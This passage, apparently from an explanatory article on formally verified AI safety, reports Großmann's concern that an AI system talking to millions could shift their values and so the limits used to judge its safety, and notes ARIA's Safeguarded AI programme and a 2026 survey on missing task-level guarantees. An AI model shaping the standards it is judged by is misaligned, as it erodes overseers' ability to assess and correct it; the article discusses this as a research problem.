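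Großmann adds that the right specification may change. An AI system that talks to millions of people can change their values, including those they would use to judge it. If people gradually come to accept AI systems making decisions for them, an old limit on such decisions may no longer reflect what they want. The certificate would still hold under the old limit, but updating the limit would let the system influence the standard used to judge its safety.

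The British research agency ARIA has funded work on the approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led. The goal is still distant for agents based on language models. A 2026 survey by Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's plans at the level of whole tasks.
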